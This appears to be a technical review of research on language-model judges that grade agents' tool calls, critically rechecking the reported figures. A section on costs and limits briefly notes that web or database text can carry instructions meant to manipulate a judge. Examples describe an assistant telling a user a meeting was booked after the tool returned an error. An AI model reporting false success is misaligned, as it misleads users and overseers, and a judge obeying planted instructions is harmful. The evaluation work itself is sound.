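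One case therefore points to an error by the judges and the other to an error in the label, but two cases are too few to show which is more common. A developer with some labelled data can find out by reading the responses that pass without the label and fail with it. For GPT-5 and GPT-Realtime-1.5, that would be at least about 17 responses per voice, which would take an afternoon to read.

Research on other tasks has found that judges make errors both with and without a reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges given only a reference answer give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several judges does not help, because they all use the same incomplete reference. The paper also cites evidence that judges without a reference give wrong answers too much credit.

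In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested when a reference helps a judge. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of correct items it accepts, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the judge sees besides the output | Questions with one right answer | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
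| The source material | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| A reference answer or summary | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge a reference helped a great deal on questions with one right answer, though some of that gain was automatic because a correct answer repeats the reference. For summaries, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it saw only the article, and 70% when it also saw a good human-written reference summary. Kumar and colleagues believe the judge treated accurate sentences as unsupported when the reference summary did not cover the same point. The summary result comes from one dataset and one judge, and the question-answering run was exploratory.

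Showing the judge a gold label should help when a request has essentially one correct tool call, such as booking a 30-minute meeting with Dana Reyes at 3 pm. But a request to find a hotel in Portland has several good responses, and a judge shown one of them as the gold label may reject the rest.

### Judges that did worse with the label

Verma and colleagues found that the gold label did not help every judge in AgentJudgeBench. The table shows, in percent, each judge's alignment with the programmatic scorer, averaged over the four open-weight generators, and its alignment on call order alone.

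| Judge | Overall, with label | Overall, without | Change in points | Order, with label | Order, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 85.6 | +3.5 | 84.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.6 | 85.6 | +3.0 | 82.9 | 79.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.8 | 85.6 | +0.2 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.6 | 84.8 | −0.2 | 86.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9 | 86.4 | −1.5 | 72.3 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 86.1 | −3.9 | 64.2 | 80.4 |

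The losses shrink slightly when GPT-5.4's own plans are included, to 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.6 for Gemini. They are larger on easy requests, at 2.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 5.6 for Gemini. On hard requests, Gemini loses only 0.7 points and GPT-5.4 gains 1.1.

One reason is that judges without the label almost always give full marks, which scores well on easy requests. A judge that starts deducting marks therefore has more room to do worse on those requests.

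Gemini's alignment fell only on the order of calls, by 16 points. Verma and colleagues attribute the fall to over-anchoring, meaning that the judge sticks to the order in the gold label and penalises other orders that would work equally well. But this would make the judge agree more with the programmatic scorer, which also penalises those orders because it compares the plan with the gold label position by position.

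The published case studies describe the opposite behaviour. In one, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in some cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature. The plan left out the shelf-life call, and the scorer gave it 0.67 for order. With the label, Gemini gave it 1.0 because the calls that were present came in a logical order. Without the label, Gemini gave it 0.5, which is closer to the scorer's value, but cited a supposedly redundant call rather than the missing one.

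Another case, which the paper uses to illustrate an error by Gemini, seems to contain a mistake. The plan had three calls, two of which were in the gold label, and the paper gives the scorer's value for coverage as 0.67 because of the extra call. But the paper's formula for coverage ignores extra calls, so the value should be 1.0, which is the score Gemini gave when shown the label.

These cases could not have shown Gemini being too strict. Verma and colleagues drew them from 1,322 hard records, which they had selected because Gemini's score was higher than the scorer's with the label, but no higher or only barely higher without it.

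But Gemini must often have given plans less credit than the scorer did, presumably including plans in exactly the gold order. On easy requests planned by Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini with the label reached 90.5% alignment, while a judge that always gave full marks would reach about 96.1%. A judge that erred only by giving too much credit would align at least as well as that, because full marks are the most credit it can give.

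The wording of the prompt is one possible cause. The version with the label asks whether prerequisites come earlier in the plan, while the version without it asks whether analysis comes before decisions. The first question may lead a judge to look for dependencies between calls and find problems that are not there. Other researchers could check this, because the released verdicts include a one-sentence justification for each score. Until then, a developer who has gold labels and cares about strict order is better off checking the order with code, which compares positions perfectly.

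### A deliberately wrong label

Verma and colleagues tested the anchoring explanation by replacing the gold label with one from a randomly chosen record with the same dependency pattern. Two judges then scored plans by Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows their alignment with the original, correct scorer, in percent. It gives two figures for the right label because the figures reported for this test differ from those in the main experiment.

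| Judge | Difficulty | Right label, this test | Right label, main experiment | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Easy | 96.6 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Medium | 92.3 | 93.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Hard | 84.6 | 87.5 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | 90.7 | 90.5 | 92.5 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medium | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard | 78.9 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 84.6 |

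On medium and hard requests, Gemini's alignment was the same with the wrong label as with the right one. On easy requests, it was slightly higher with the wrong label. Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference regardless of its content, while QwQ ignores a reference that makes no sense.

The figures point almost the other way for Gemini. A label from another record will usually name entirely different tools. A judge that accepted it as correct would give the plan 0 for tool selection, order and coverage. The easy plans average 96.1% on the scorer's four measures, which add up to 3.844 out of 4. Argument structure can contribute at most 1, so the other three measures add up to at least 2.844. Even with perfect alignment on arguments, the judge's overall alignment could be no more than

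$$\frac{(3 - 2.844) + 1}{4} \approx 29\%$$

Gemini's was 92.5%, so it must have disregarded most of what the wrong label contained. Something in the prompts with a label did lower its scores, but it may have been the wording rather than the label, because the two versions of the prompt also define the measures differently. A better control would keep the wording of the reference-aware prompt and leave the label blank.

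The contrast between Gemini and QwQ depends on which figures are right. In the test, QwQ's scores in the three conditions differ by at most 1.1 points, which is weak evidence of how it treats a label. With the main experiment's figures, the right label helped QwQ by about 3 points on hard requests and the wrong one did not, which would support Verma and colleagues' reading of QwQ. But with those same figures, Gemini scored 3.3 points higher on hard requests with the right label than with the wrong one, so the label's contents would have mattered to Gemini too.

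In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of this experiment on factual questions. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, such as a different person's name, and told 13 judges to grade answers by the reference provided, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should have passed.

Many judges relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference they were shown. When the reference answer was replaced with a random term of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the reference. When the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, the problem almost disappeared.

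So judges do not generally accept whatever reference they receive, although Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not test Gemini or Claude models. Overruling a reference is a mistake when the reference depends on something the judge does not know, such as the company's refund policy. It is useful when the label is wrong, as with the expected total of "1628" in τ²-Bench, which still included two cancelled flights. A developer can ask the judge to report conflicts between the label and the request separately from its score, and have a person review those items.

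### Can a judge grade what it cannot solve?

A model that cannot make the right call may also be unable to recognise one without a gold label. The best study of this question, *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), does not cover tool calls, but it separates the two abilities.

Lin and colleagues had 11 judge models answer questions from 21 tasks, including mathematics, multiple-choice exams and writing. The judges then decided whether answers by three other, mostly weaker models were correct. On the exam questions, every model scored much higher as a judge on questions it had answered correctly than on the rest. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 88.8% on the questions it had answered correctly and 32.7% on the others.

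Most of that gap may have little to do with skill. The score is F1, which combines the share of passed answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that pass. If a share $c$ of the answers is correct, a judge that passes everything unread gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1 + c}$$

Questions that the judge can answer are usually easier, so the other models tend to get them right too. If, to use invented figures, those models were right on 80% of these questions and 20% of the rest, a judge that passes every answer would score 89% and 33%. That gap is almost exactly the one for Llama 3.1 405B.

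Lin and colleagues recognised this problem and controlled for whether the judged answer was correct. Let $G$ record whether the judge solved the question, $J$ whether its verdict was right, and $A$ whether the judged answer was correct. The partial correlation removes the part of the link between $G$ and $J$ that runs through $A$:

$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

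The remaining link between solving and judging was generally weak. Whether the answer was correct mattered more, because the judges tended to pass too many answers. On average, the share they passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. A high score on a tool-calling leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model will be a good judge of tool calls.

Smaller studies disagree about how closely the two abilities are linked:

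- *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) asked two models to find the first wrong step in a solution. They were 34 to 46 points more accurate on problems they had solved themselves. Harder problems may simply make both jobs harder.
- *Cliff* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B located the first mistake in students' solutions reliably, although they solved noticeably fewer problems than the strongest model tested.
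- *S2J* (2025) found that better solvers were better judges, but that models often misjudged problems they could solve.

Judges often fail to use their ability to solve a task when judging it, so Lin and colleagues had each judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as the reference. This raised the correlation between performance at solving and at judging by 0.35 on average. The stronger correlation makes it easier to choose a judge by its ability to solve the task, but it doesn't necessarily mean better verdicts, because a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct one.

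The same method is easy to apply to tool calls, with the judge writing the call it would have made and then comparing the agent's call with it. For the meeting with Dana Reyes, this should catch a booking at 3 am, because the judge would have written 15:00. For the hotel in Portland, the judge could fail a sensible question because the judge would have searched first, which is the same problem the narrow label caused. A difference between the two calls is therefore better treated as a reason to look again than as an automatic fail.

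## Judges that see tool results or inspect the environment

A judge often can't tell whether a call was right from the request, the schemas and the call alone. The missing facts may be in the tool's reply, a database or a company directory. In one benchmark, two judges were much better at separating good runs from bad ones when they had access to such evidence. But one of them still passed more than half of the failed database tasks, mostly because it misread the evidence or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

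### What each kind of evidence can show

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that a judge cannot solve by reading more carefully. The written record may omit the state of the outside world, and the verdict may depend on facts the judge does not know. Both problems affect the meeting with Dana Reyes. Even a call that matches the gold label exactly, with the right name, 15:00 and 30 minutes, can go wrong in ways that a judge can detect only with more evidence.

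| Evidence | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Tool result | The calendar service returned an error, but the assistant told the user that the meeting was booked |
| Database changes | The assistant tried again after a timeout and created the meeting twice |
| Files | The company's booking policy does not allow internal meetings that afternoon |
| Web search | 14 May 2026 is Ascension Day, a public holiday in Germany, where Dana works |
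| The judge's own queries | The directory lists two people named Dana Reyes, and the invitation went to the wrong one |

Tool results are the easiest of these to get, because the agent's own run has already produced them. But they cover only what the agent looked up. If the assistant never searched the directory, the second Dana won't appear in any tool result, and the judge can find her only by searching for itself.

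Tool results and the state of the environment show a judge what happened, but they replace only part of a gold label because the judge still has to work out from the request what should have happened. For example, a calendar entry for 3 am proves that the booking went through, but the judge must notice that the user said 3 pm.

### How a judge gathers evidence

You and colleagues use the term "agentic judge" for a judge that carries out checks and uses their results in its verdict. They describe the process as a loop. Let $E_t$ be everything the judge has to go on after $t$ checks. The judge uses $E_t$ to pick its next check, $c_t$, which returns a result, $r_t$. It then updates its record:

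$$E_{t+1} = \text{update}(E_t, c_t, r_t)$$

After the last check, the judge bases its verdict on the whole record. For the meeting, the process might go as follows:

1. **Plan:** The judge lists what must be true. There should be one new meeting, with the right Dana, at 3 pm, for 30 minutes.
2. **Query:** It looks up the calendar for 14 May and searches the directory for "Dana Reyes".
3. **Compare:** The calendar entry has the right time and length, but the directory lists one Dana in sales and another in legal. The judge searches the user's earlier messages, which all concern a sales project, and sees that the invitation went to legal.
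4. **Decide:** It fails the call and cites the directory and the invitation.

The search through earlier messages was not in the plan. Some judges can add a check like this when a result raises a new question, while others follow a fixed list.

An early example is *SAGE* (2025), first known as TALE, which checks free-form answers against the web. In each round, a language model writes a search query and summarises up to three results. The program adds each summary to a running record. After a set number of rounds, the judge reads the whole record and gives a yes/no verdict with its reasons. The same loop would work with calendar and directory queries instead of web searches, which are little help with a private calendar.

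A long list of checks can also make a wrong verdict look well supported. For example, if the judge's directory search returned only the first match, all its later checks would be about the wrong person. You et al. therefore recommend assessing the plan and observations as well as the final verdict.

### The same judges with and without tools

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much tools help a judge, using 155 tasks and 516 recorded trajectories. The tasks cover web research, work with files and databases, and office software. For all tasks except web research, they replayed the agent's recorded actions in a separate copy of the environment. A judge with tools could then open the files, query the database or inspect the screen, while a judge without tools had only the written record.

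They ran two judges both ways and measured F1, averaged over seven task categories. The table adds Youden's J (1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates), calculated from their published error rates and averaged the same way.

| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools | J without tools | J with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0% | 72.4% | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5% | 77.3% | 0.29 | 0.50 |

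The published error rates imply that a judge that passed everything would get an F1 of about 67%, which is higher than either judge scored without tools. Only 4 of the 13 models that Shi and colleagues tested without tools scored above 67%. J, which gives no credit for passing everything, rose with tools for both judges in all seven categories.

The file and database tasks most resemble ordinary tool calls. The table shows how often each judge passed a failed run (FPR) and failed a successful one (FNR).

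| Judge and task | FPR without tools | FPR with tools | FNR without tools | FNR with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, files | 42.3% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, databases | 45.9% | 34.6% | 26.2% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, files | 49.8% | 49.3% | 30.5% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, databases | 69.8% | 56.6% | 11.3% | 6.4% |

On file tasks, tools nearly eliminated DeepSeek's rejections of good runs but did not reduce how often it passed bad ones. A developer who wants a judge to catch failures would gain very little from that improvement.

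In more than 90% of DeepSeek's wrong verdicts on file and database tasks, the model had misread a tool's output or reasoned badly from correct evidence. In the rest, it had skipped a tool or chosen the wrong one.

Some of these errors are debatable. One task was to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, and the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge considered both readings of the instruction and accepted the agent's as defensible, but the official script required every copy to move. In another case, the judge correctly found that the required file did not exist, but the recorded verdict was a pass, perhaps because the software extracted the wrong part of the judge's reply.

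Using a stronger model can help as much as adding tools. Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of 75.1% without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. In a smaller test with four more models, tools raised F1 in 11 of 12 comparisons, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 69.8% to 62.7% on file tasks. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5-mini did better with medium effort than with low or high, and DeepSeek did about equally well with its reasoning mode on or off.

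Shi and colleagues chose tasks that call for outside evidence, so the gains are probably larger than a developer would see on simple requests. On three benchmarks where a judge compares two fixed responses, You and colleagues found no consistent advantage for agentic judges. On one of them, JudgeBench, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary reasoning judge 67.7%. The judges use different underlying models, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but it makes sense that tools help less when there is no environment to inspect.

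### Errors planted in research agents' work

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether judges notice errors in a record that includes the tool results. The records came from research agents, which search for information over many steps and then write a report with citations. For each test, a language model inserted one error in one place in a recorded run and changed nothing else. Two annotators checked that the new version contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit introduced no other serious error. The annotators agreed well (kappa 0.86).

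The benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 such pairs: 132 with an error in tool use, 140 in reasoning and 200 in the final report. Judges scored the two versions separately and got a pair right only if they scored the original higher. The table shows the share of tool-use pairs that the three best judges and the best open-weight judge got right.

| Planted error | Pairs | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
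|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure: the wrong tool | 11 | 63.6% | 81.8% | 90.9% | 36.4% |
| Faithfulness: a dropped constraint, a wrong argument value or an off-topic result | 67 | 59.7% | 49.3% | 55.2% | 28.4% |
| Groundedness: a citation that does not support the claim, or a fact found in no source | 54 | 46.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% | 24.1% |
| All tool use | 132 | 54.5% | 53.0% | 50.8% | 27.3% |

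The best scores were 54.5% for tool use, 47.5% for the final report, and 45.7% for reasoning.

The strongest judges detected wrong tools more reliably than ungrounded claims. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of 11 wrong tools but only 20 of 54 ungrounded claims, a gap too large to be chance even with so few wrong-tool pairs. Wrong tools are probably easier to detect because a judge can recognise an unsuitable tool from the request and the call, but has to check a claim against long search results to see that it is ungrounded. Most of the weaker judges did badly on both.

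The best judges may have noticed some of the errors in the almost half of pairs they got wrong, because a tie counts as a failure and a judge can notice a small fault without lowering its score for a long run. One planted error in the final reports was "admit" where the grammar required "admits", which hardly justifies a lower mark out of five. Ties probably also explain scores near zero, such as Qwen3-32B's 1.5% on the tool-use pairs, which is far below what random scoring would achieve. But a wrong argument value or an invented fact should lower a run's score, and the best judges often gave the faulty version an equal or higher one.

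Judges did much better when they scored one step at a time. On the reasoning errors, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. In this version of the test, though, the judge scored the step that contained the error. A developer wouldn't know which step was faulty and would have to score every step, risking a false alarm each time.

A judge that gives only an overall score can easily let a single unsupported claim pass. Asking the judge whether the tool results support each claim or argument value may work better, although REFLECT did not test this.

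### A judge and a rule that test different things

Even when a judge has the full record, its verdict can differ from that of another sensible check on the same record. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, had three models answer questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 open-source Python projects. The models could list folders and read files. Elkoussy and Perez then applied three checks to the resulting 1,917 runs:

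- **A rule:** Fixed code extracts every file path, function name and other identifier from the answer. The answer passes if each one appears in a file that the agent read.
- **A judge with the trace:** DeepSeek-V4-Pro receives the question, the tool calls, their results and the answer, and decides whether the results support every factual claim.
- **A judge without the trace:** The same model receives only the question and the answer, and decides whether the answer is correct.

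The rule and the judge with the trace agreed on 77.6% of the runs. The rule passed 20.9% of them and the judge 6.4%, so chance alone would produce agreement on

$$0.209 \times 0.064 + 0.791 \times 0.936 \approx 75.4\%$$

The judge and the rule agree on 77.6% of runs, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.09. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa to class imbalance, since both checks failed most runs. They also conclude that the judge treated passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. Their own rates contradict this. Together with the 77.6% agreement, those rates imply that about 2.5% of runs passed both checks and about 4% passed the judge but failed the rule, so most of the runs that the judge accepted had broken the rule.

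The low kappa makes sense because the checks test different things. "I don't know" passes the rule because it contains no names to look up. A wrong answer can also pass if the agent read the file the answer names. The rule fails a correct answer if the agent saw the path in a folder listing but never opened the file, because listings don't count, whereas the judge's prompt accepts evidence from any tool result. Neither check is simply a worse version of the other, and a developer who saw only the 77.6% might wrongly treat them as interchangeable.

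The judge without the trace had a different task, so Elkoussy and Perez compared its verdicts with the known locations instead of the rule. When the agents had the standard prompt, it judged 62.8% of the answers correctly. Around 64% of those answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have done slightly better. When a stricter prompt told the agents to refuse if they had not read the evidence, the judge was right on 67.4% of the answers, about 6 points better than rejecting everything.

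### Costs and limits

Giving a judge evidence lengthens its input and slows its work. Shi and colleagues tested only two judges with tools on the full benchmark because of the cost. DeepSeek's verdicts improved as its turn limit rose, with the largest gains at the lowest limits, so allowing a few queries may be worthwhile. Truncating tool results saves money but can remove a value the judge needs, as happened with the rental car's ID number.

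Some actions are not safe to repeat. Replaying a run is harmless in a test copy of a calendar, but in the real one it could send Dana a second invitation. A judge should therefore normally have read-only access. It should also check the calendar soon after the run, because Dana may have moved the meeting by the next day, which would make a correct booking look wrong. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out tasks whose answers change quickly, such as those about prices.

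Stopping an agent partway through can do damage too. If the agent has cancelled the old meeting and a check then blocks it from booking the new one, the user is left with no meeting. Elkoussy and Perez warn about such half-finished changes and note that the right response may be to undo the earlier steps or bring in a person.

The evidence may also be private. To check one booking, a judge might have to read Dana's whole calendar, including a medical appointment. You et al. point out that a judge that stores its findings for later cases can leak them, and that text from the web or a database can contain instructions meant to manipulate the judge. A developer can limit both risks by giving the judge only the fields it needs, which for the meeting are the time, length and attendees.

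### When a rule or state check is better

If a developer can write down exactly what must be true, code should check it. Code costs almost nothing to run, gives the same verdict every time and can report which condition failed. Shi and colleagues themselves used scripts, with a manual review, to determine the correct verdicts on file and database tasks.

A live request has no expected final state, but many rules hold for every request. A refund must not exceed the original payment, one booking request must not create two meetings, and the assistant must not report success after an error. AgentLTL also has rules about order, such as:

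`Before(search_directory, create_meeting)`

This rule holds if the first directory search comes before the first booking, so software can block a booking that would break it. Violations of other rules, such as failing to confirm a booking, can only be detected after the run ends.

Someone has to write these rules, and a badly written one will fail good runs every time. Rules also can't settle whether 3 pm is a fair reading of "mid-afternoon", or whether the assistant should have asked which Dana the user meant. It is sensible to run the rules first and use the judge only for questions like these.

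## Agreement with human raters

In the studies that compare judges with people most carefully, a judge's pass/fail verdict on an agent's complete run matches the human verdict about 76% to 91% of the time. Two people agree with each other about 89% of the time. The studies of single responses and planned calls, from Dialpad and ServiceNow, support much weaker conclusions. Judges with nearly the same overall agreement with people can make opposite mistakes, with one passing too many bad runs and another failing too many good ones.

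### Three experts and four judges

Ma and colleagues drew 100 trajectories at random from MM-ToolSandBox, 20 from each of five agent set-ups. Three experts in tool-calling agents labelled every trajectory as a pass or a fail without seeing any judge's verdict. They had the same instructions, completion criteria and database changes as the judges. The majority passed 44 runs and failed 56. Four judges scored the same runs:

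| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Bad runs passed (FPR) | Good runs failed (FNR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.741 | 10 of 56 (17.9%) | 3 of 44 (6.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.709 | 2 of 56 (3.6%) | 12 of 44 (27.3%) |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.677 | 9 of 56 (16.1%) | 7 of 44 (15.9%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.578 | 2 of 56 (3.6%) | 18 of 44 (40.9%) |

GPT-5.4's kappa of 0.578 is only moderate on the usual scale, although Ma and colleagues describe all four kappas as substantial. With 100 trajectories, each kappa could be off by about 0.15 in either direction, so the ranking of the top three judges is unreliable.

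Qwen and Claude differ by only 0.03 in kappa, but they differ much more in the kind of mistakes they make. Ten of Qwen's 13 mistakes were bad runs that it passed, while 12 of Claude's 14 were good runs that it failed. Claude was right on 32 of its 34 passes and 54 of its 66 fails, and Qwen was right on 41 of its 51 passes and 46 of its 49 fails. Claude would therefore be the better choice for approving runs automatically, and Qwen for rejecting them.

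Ma and colleagues chose Claude as their main judge partly because it had the lowest false positive rate. GPT-5.4 had the same rate, but it marked six more good runs as failures than Claude did.

The experts agreed with each other well, with an average kappa of 0.78 and raw agreement of 89.3% between pairs. With three raters and two options, either all three pairs agree on a trajectory or only one pair does. If $u$ is the share of trajectories on which all three experts agreed, then

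$$u + \frac{1-u}{3} = 0.893 \qquad u = 0.84$$

So the experts split two to one on 16 of the 100 trajectories.

Ma and colleagues consider Claude's kappa of 0.709 close to the experts' 0.78, but Claude's kappa measures its agreement with the majority, while the experts' kappa measures agreement between individuals. Claude's average agreement with an individual expert could be as low as 81%, if none of its 14 mistakes fell on the 16 split runs, or as high as 90%, if all of them did. Claude may therefore agree with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or clearly less well.

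The study is good evidence that a judge can apply a written rubric much as experts do. It can't show whether the rubric captures what users want, because the experts worked from the judge's instructions. The study also used completion criteria, so it is a poor guide to judging from only a request and the tool schemas.

### Choosing between two judges

Laskar and colleagues sampled 200 CONFETTI cases in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave opposite verdicts. Two of the paper's co-authors, both experts in language processing, chose the better verdict in each case. They preferred Gemini's in 52% of cases and GPT-5's in 48%. The paper does not report whether the experts knew which judge had given which verdict, or how often they agreed with each other.

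The 95% interval for Gemini's share is:

$$0.52 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{200}} \approx 45\% \text{ to } 59\%$$

The real uncertainty may be greater, because the same request can appear several times in different voices. The result gives no reason to prefer either judge, but it does not prove that the two are equally good on these cases. The experts would also have split about evenly if the cases were so unclear that they were close to guessing.

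Laskar and colleagues describe their reference-free method as validated against human preferences, but their sample includes only cases where the judges disagreed. Suppose, for illustration, that the judges agree on 85% of responses. If people would accept 95% of those shared verdicts, each judge is right about 88% of the time overall. If people would accept only 70%, each judge is right about 67% of the time. The 52% to 48% result on the disagreements is equally compatible with both.

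Both judges can make the same mistake, as they did when they passed the direct answer about Jamaica's capital without the gold label. A study of disagreements leaves out such cases. The experts could have filled this gap by labeling a random sample of the cases on which the judges agreed.

### One annotator who saw the answer

Verma and colleagues used people mainly to check the programmatic scorer behind AgentJudgeBench. They chose 120 hard records, 20 for each pattern of dependency between calls, and deliberately included many flawed plans. One annotator reviewed each record with its request, schemas, plan, gold label and the scorer's four values, then agreed or disagreed with each value. Annotators did not see the judges' verdicts.

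The human raters accepted 445 of the 480 values, or 92.7%. Agreement was lowest for argument structure, at 82.5%. In about 16 of the 21 disagreements there, the plan had extra arguments that the schema allowed but the gold label lacked. The nine disagreements about tool selection included cases where the plan used an equivalent tool with a different name or added a reasonable extra call.

These figures probably overstate how well the scorer matches independent human judgement, because the annotators saw its values before giving their own opinions. They accepted 97.5% of its values for the order of calls, even though the scorer penalises harmless swaps such as the one in the $184.73 example. They might have objected more often if they had scored the order themselves first.

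Verma and colleagues then replaced the 35 rejected values with the annotators' corrections and measured the judges' alignment again. The judges had the gold label in their prompts.

| Judge | Alignment with the scorer | Alignment with human verdicts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2% | 79.4% | −2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.1% | 74.5% | −3.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 74.3% | −8.6 |
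| GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 71.2% | −7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.0% | 70.2% | −8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 68.0% | −10.2 |

GPT-OSS-120B came closest to the human verdicts. Verma and colleagues write that it led both rankings and that QwQ-32B fell to fourth place, but in their own figures QwQ-32B was first against the scorer and third against the human verdicts. Their reported rank correlation of 0.26 also fits the order in the figures.

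A more serious problem is the size of the changes. Even if every correction moved a value all the way from 0 to 1 or back, correcting 35 of 480 values could change a judge's average alignment by at most

$$\frac{35}{480} \approx 7.3 \text{ points}$$

Four of the six judges' scores fell by more than that. Something else must differ between the two columns, and this ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a judge until the authors explain the discrepancy.

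The sample is also unusual, because only 0.83% of calls in the whole benchmark have extra arguments as their only structural fault. Verma and colleagues calculate that giving all of those calls full credit would change each judge's alignment by less than 0.1 points. Because these judges saw the gold label, even a corrected ranking would be little help to a developer who has no labels.

### A company's own comparison

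Credal's *Tool Calling Quality, pt 1* (2026) is a company report on 450 agent sessions. Credal, which sells a platform for running AI agents, hoped to replace most of its human labelling with a panel of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, and have a Claude Opus model give the final verdict. The panel and the human raters separately labelled whether the agent completed the task, worked efficiently and used tools appropriately, and whether it got stuck in a loop.

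Credal gives the initial agreement between the panel and human raters as roughly 60% in one place and 66.6% in another. Agreement was only 48% on tool use. The panel was stricter than the people. It often marked a task as partly complete when people considered it done despite imperfect formatting, and often judged a tool call unnecessary when people found it reasonable.

Credal then resolved the disagreements in 61 sessions by hand, turned its decisions into rules and had a language model apply them to 280 more sessions. Agreement with the human labels on tool use rose from 48% to 95%, but the model's labels partly depended on the human ones. The rules told it to keep a human label of "appropriate use" unless at least two calls were clearly redundant. A fair test would give the panel the new rules and compare its verdicts with human labels on new sessions.

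The initial figures are more useful, because the people and the panel worked separately and had no gold labels. But Credal does not report the number of raters or how often the raters agreed with each other. Some labels also had more than two levels, such as "efficient", "slightly over" and "wasteful", which makes exact agreement harder than with pass or fail.

### Judges of phone agents

Phone agents tap and type on a screen instead of calling functions, but their judges must also decide from a long record whether the agent did what the user asked.

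Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, tested agents on 26 specially built iPhone apps. Four annotators divided 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 among themselves. They marked each run as a pass or a fail, along with 1,094 smaller criteria, such as whether the agent had sent a particular message. Six judges scored the same runs:

| Judge | Kappa with people | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
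| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

The published error counts imply that the annotators passed 52 of the runs, or 41%. GPT-5.4 failed 27 of those 52 and passed one of the 76 bad runs. It was also the strictest judge in the study by Ma and colleagues, where it failed 18 of 44 good runs. The two teams used different tasks and prompts, so this strictness is unlikely to be specific to one test. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with people much better, a good reason not to choose a judge by general ability alone.

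GPT-5.4 Mini, the main judge in *iOSWorld*, made few mistakes, but the kind of mistake depended on the task. Its three mistakes on single-app tasks were all bad runs that it passed, and its five on multi-app tasks were all good runs that it failed. It agreed with the annotators on all 27 criteria about tapping or selecting something, but disagreed on 15% of the 166 criteria about the agent's reports and answers. A judge of the office assistant would probably be better at checking whether the assistant called `create_meeting` than whether it summarised Dana's calendar correctly.

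Jang and colleagues also collected human labels for 32 runs by each of two other agents. GPT-5.4 Mini's kappa with these labels was 0.60 for one agent and 0.49 for the other. With so few runs, the drop from 0.77 could be due to chance, but a developer can't assume that agreement measured on one agent will hold for another.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that is closer to reference-free judging. The judges received the user's instruction and the record of the run, but no human-written criteria for the task. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by four agents on Android apps, with two to four students labelling each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and the students settled disagreements by discussion.

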